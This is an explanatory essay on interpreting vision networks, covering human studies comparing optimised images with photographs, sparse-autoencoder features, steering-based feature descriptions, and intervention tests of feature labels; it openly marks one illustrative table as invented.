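Defenders of optimised images claim that these images isolate what causes a unit to respond. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this claim in 2021 by asking people to predict the effect of an intervention. They took photographs that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies of each. In one copy they placed a 90×90-pixel square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other they placed it where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly.

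There were five groups of 50 online participants, each with a different kind of reference.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimised images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred outside one patch | 66–67% |

References of any kind raised accuracy by only about seven percentage points. Participants could do fairly well without them because covering the main object often has the greatest effect. A simple rule that always chose the copy with the main object more visible was correct about 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores.

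This result weakens the defenders' claim more than the first study does because the task concerns causes directly. If optimised images isolated the relevant feature in a way people could use, the group that saw them should have had a clear lead. But a square of fixed size may cover an eye together with the fur around it, so the test can't separate causes that lie close together. Accuracy also varied greatly between units and tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects. The study is good evidence against a large general advantage, but optimised images might still help with particular units.

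### Larger networks and answers by elimination

Researchers had reason to hope that larger networks would be easier to interpret, because networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, and a network with more units may have less need to use one unit for several features. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the photograph-matching task with nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) and included versions of CLIP trained on 400 million images. More than 1,900 participants gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

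With photographs as references, participants scored about 80% for every network, though slightly lower for the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than for GoogLeNet. Photographs were more helpful than optimised images throughout. Adversarial training made ResNet-50's optimised images significantly more helpful, but photographs were still far better. This improvement fits the finding that adversarial training makes model metamers easier to recognise. All the scores fell sharply when the group made the task harder by choosing photographs with less extreme activations.

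Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a weakness in this task. If the weakly activating references all show corn, a participant can reject a new photograph of corn and choose the other without knowing what the unit responds to. To measure the effect, they replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images give little or no information about the feature, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

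The correction reverses the order of the two networks. Participants in the 2023 study scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, but ResNet-50's score is only 23 points above its new baseline, while the transformer's is 26 or 27 points above its own. Small differences between networks in that study are therefore unreliable.

Elimination is less of a problem for the main result of Borowski and colleagues, that participants scored higher with photographs than with optimised images. The result held even when participants saw only one strongly activating reference and had no weakly activating ones to help them eliminate answers. But elimination may well have raised the scores in the version with 18 references.

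### The case for synthetic images

Photographs are biased too, because they show a feature along with whatever usually accompanies it, such as the grass around a bird's beak. An optimised image may leave out these surroundings. The 2021 experiment did not show that this helps people in general, but it can still help with a particular unit.

The choice of photographs can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues show mathematically that natural images selected for exceeding an activation threshold tend to barely exceed it. For example, if each further unit of activation makes an image ten times rarer, 90% of the images above a threshold of 10 lie between 10 and 11. A small change in the threshold can then replace most of the examples. Taking only the nine images with the highest activations partly avoids this problem, but the selection then depends on which photographs are in the dataset.

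Optimisation is also more flexible. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues point out that a researcher can use it to find how an image would have to change to activate a second neuron as well, or to follow how a feature develops during training. A fixed collection of photographs may contain no suitable example. They also acknowledge that photographs can show what activates a neuron weakly or moderately, whereas optimisation usually gives only an extreme case.

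The best defence of optimised images is that they give researchers hypotheses to test with other methods. Leavitt and Morcos accept this use, since they regard intuition as a necessary starting point. The images are useful in this way if they help researchers notice something they would have missed with photographs alone, even if they are no better than photographs for prediction. We don't know how often this happens, because none of these experiments counted new hypotheses. In the 2021 experiment, a mixture of five photographs and four optimised images was no more helpful than either kind alone.

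### Features found by a sparse autoencoder

Recent work has largely replaced single units with directions, which are weighted combinations of units. The usual reason is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by letting features share them. Suppose a layer has two units and three features:

- fur has the direction (1, 0);
- wheels have the direction (0, 1);
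- grids have the direction (0.6, 0.8).

A grid might then produce the activations (3, 4). Taken separately, the units suggest a mixture of fur and wheels, although the image contains neither. A simpler description is 5 times the grid direction, (0.6, 0.8).

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for such descriptions. It turns a vector of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct x from that list:

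z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b.

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vector b to make the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. W_dec contains one direction for each feature. No one specifies the features in advance. Colin and colleagues used ten times as many features as the layer had units, so a layer with 768 units had 7,680 features, of which at most 38 could be active at any position.

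These features are easier to interpret than units, but they depend partly on the autoencoder used to extract them. When Colin and colleagues retrained each autoencoder from a different random start, only 50% to 84% of the features had a reasonably similar counterpart in the second version, depending on the network. The reconstructions also left between 10% and 29% of the variation in the activations unexplained. A clear label for one feature may therefore describe a product of the autoencoder's training as well as something in the network.

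### Photographs with highlighted patches

Researchers now usually present a feature as a set of photographs with the relevant patches highlighted. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a standard vision transformer, and annotated about 6,600 features by hand. Showing the most strongly activating patch alongside the whole photograph made features considerably easier to interpret.

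The transformer divides an image into a grid of patches, and one feature in the first layer responded to L-shaped corners only if they fitted within a single patch. A viewer could hardly have discovered this from whole photographs. Another feature, a few layers later, responded to the foreheads of different animals. Features generally progressed from colours and lines to parts and objects, as in convolutional networks.

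To compare features with single neurons, the researchers scored visualisations of both as 1, 0.5 or 0 for interpretability, without knowing which kind they were rating. Sixteen people without experience in the field did the same. Both groups rated the features as clearer than the neurons in every layer, though features in the middle layers were harder to understand. Some of these responded to the space between two objects or to vanishing points. The ratings measure whether a person thinks there is a clear pattern, so they don't show that the interpretation is correct.

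Highlighting also needs a control. Leavitt and Morcos discuss methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. Many of these methods produced nearly the same map after researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, and some maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector. Marking the patches where a feature is active avoids this problem because it displays the activations themselves. But it still shows where the feature responds, not necessarily what it responds to.

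### Pointing to features and describing them

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. Participants saw an optimised image of a sparse-autoencoder feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it and heatmaps of the relevant areas. In the first task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. In the second, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

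The click score adjusts for chance. The program ranks the photograph's pixels by the feature's response and finds where the average response falls in this ranking. A click at the average scores 50, and a click at the maximum scores 100. Suppose the average falls above 60% of the pixels, and a participant clicks on a pixel that ranks above 90%. The click covers (90 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 75% of the distance between the average and the maximum, so it scores 50 + 0.75 · 50 = 87.5.

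The study compared four foundation models (networks trained on large amounts of data for use in many tasks) with two transformers trained on labels. After quality checks, the researchers analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people. Agreement in the table is the average similarity between different participants' descriptions of the same feature, as measured by a language model. Nobody can read the correct location directly from the network, so the researchers estimated it with two heatmap methods.

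| Network | Training | Click score, main method | Click score, second method | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | No labels | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | No labels | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

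All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the label-trained network of similar size. The group concludes that more capable networks are not automatically easier to interpret. The gap is large for DINOv2 and SigLIP with either heatmap method. For DINOv3 and CLIP, it shrinks from more than six points to less than two with the second method, so the evidence from clicks is much weaker for them, though their lower agreement scores still support the conclusion.

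People were most confident about DINOv2's features but described them least consistently, which is a good reason not to accept a viewer's sense of recognition as evidence.

Features that responded in small, well-defined areas were easier to understand. Across the six networks, this property had a correlation of 0.91 with the click score. Small areas may be easier to point to, but the property also correlated with agreement between descriptions (0.82). ImageNet accuracy had no significant correlation with either measure, though with six networks only a very strong correlation could have been significant.

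The study doesn't show how much the optimised images contributed, because all participants saw them together with the photographs and heatmaps. It also tested only the last stage of each network, mostly at one size.

### Verbal descriptions from steering

Having people describe thousands of features is slow, so some groups use language models instead. The simplest way is to give a model the photographs that activate a feature most and ask what they have in common. But like a person, the model can mistakenly describe something that merely appears alongside what the feature detects.

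Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, tried to avoid this by changing the activations directly. They used vision-language models, in which a language model receives its visual information from an image encoder. The program gives the encoder a blank white image and adds one feature's direction to the activations at every position:

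x_new = x + αw,

where w is the direction and α sets the strength. It then asks the language model to describe the image. If the answer is "branches with small, dark berries", that is the proposed label for the feature.

In that example, the description based on photographs had been "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms." The group examined the 300 features on which the two methods' scores differed most. With heatmaps over complete photographs, the descriptions mislabelled a background feature as an animal in 125 cases. Blacking out everything except the active patches reduced this to 23 cases, and steering reduced it to none. These features are not a representative sample, but the comparison shows how strongly visible surroundings can affect a label.

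To test the labels, the group generated new pictures from them and measured how often the pictures activated the feature more than random photographs did. Chance would be 50%. The results for the vision-language model Gemma 3 were as follows.

| Source of the description | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Steering on a blank image | 67.5% |
| Top photographs with heatmaps | 79.1% |
| Top photographs with heatmaps, plus steering | 83.8% |

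Steering alone did worse than photographs but much better than random directions. Combining steering with photographs worked best. When the two methods independently gave similar descriptions, the descriptions based on photographs tended to score higher, so agreement between the methods is a useful sign that a label is right.

The test probably doesn't penalise labels enough for confusing an object with its background. A picture generated from "bird on a branch" contains a branch, so it can activate a branch feature even though the label names the wrong thing. Generating pictures of birds without branches and branches without birds would show which of the two activates the feature.

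Steering shares a weakness with optimised images. A direction added everywhere to a blank picture is an unusual input, and the language model has to interpret it somehow. Larger language models gave better descriptions of the same features, so the descriptions depend on the language model as well as the feature.

### From a picture to a tested claim

The fur neuron in *Feature Visualization* illustrates how to test a label. A single optimised image suggested the top of a dog's head, but several different ones suggested fur. The photographs broadly confirmed this, though they included a spoon with a similar texture and colour, so "fur-like texture" is a more accurate label than "fur".

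Olah and colleagues stopped there, but the label implies further predictions. A smooth porcelain dog should activate the neuron weakly, and a furry blanket strongly, even though the blanket has no eyes or head. If the porcelain dog produces a strong response and the blanket doesn't, the label is wrong. The test photographs should be new, since the ones used to choose the label can't test it independently.

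The next experiment changes the neuron's activations to find out whether the network uses them. The researchers who tested features in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* replaced a feature's activation with its median over a dataset. For the fur neuron, a researcher could do the same across its whole channel and measure accuracy on furry animals and on vehicles. A control channel with similar typical activations shows how much damage any such change causes. These invented figures would support the claim:

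| Photographs | Network unchanged | Fur channel changed | Control channel changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furry animals | 80% | 72% | 79% |
| Vehicles | 80% | 79% | 79% |

Accuracy on furry animals falls by eight points when the fur channel is changed, but by only one when the control channel is changed. Accuracy on vehicles hardly changes. A smaller drop after a partial change to the fur channel would be further evidence that the network uses it to recognise furry animals. If accuracy on furry animals instead stayed at 79%, that could mean either that the network doesn't use the channel or that other channels supply the same information. Changing a direction shared by several fur-related channels would help show which explanation is right.

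Another way to test the claim is to raise the fur channel's activation in photographs of smooth objects. This should increase the scores of furry animals more than those of vehicles. A similar experiment has worked in networks that generate images. Leavitt and Morcos describe how Bau and colleagues found groups of units that control whether windows or people appear in the picture.

Researchers can apply the same reasoning to a whole set of features. In the transformer study, they measured how much of a class score remained when only a selected set was free to vary:

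faithfulness = (score with the set − score with no features) / (score with all features − score with no features).

If the three scores are 9, 2 and 10, faithfulness is (9 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 87.5%. The standard transformer's average faithfulness across sets of different sizes was 94.1% with selected autoencoder features, 61.4% with selected neurons and 30.2% with random features. The selected features therefore carried most of the information the network used to make its decisions. The researchers also report that people could edit features to make ImageNet classifiers rely less on misleading associations.

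However, high faithfulness doesn't confirm that the features are labelled correctly. A set of features can account for nearly all of a dog score even if its most important feature is labelled "eyes" but responds to fur. Showing the network the furry blanket and the porcelain dog tests the label, while changing the feature's activation tests whether the network uses the feature.
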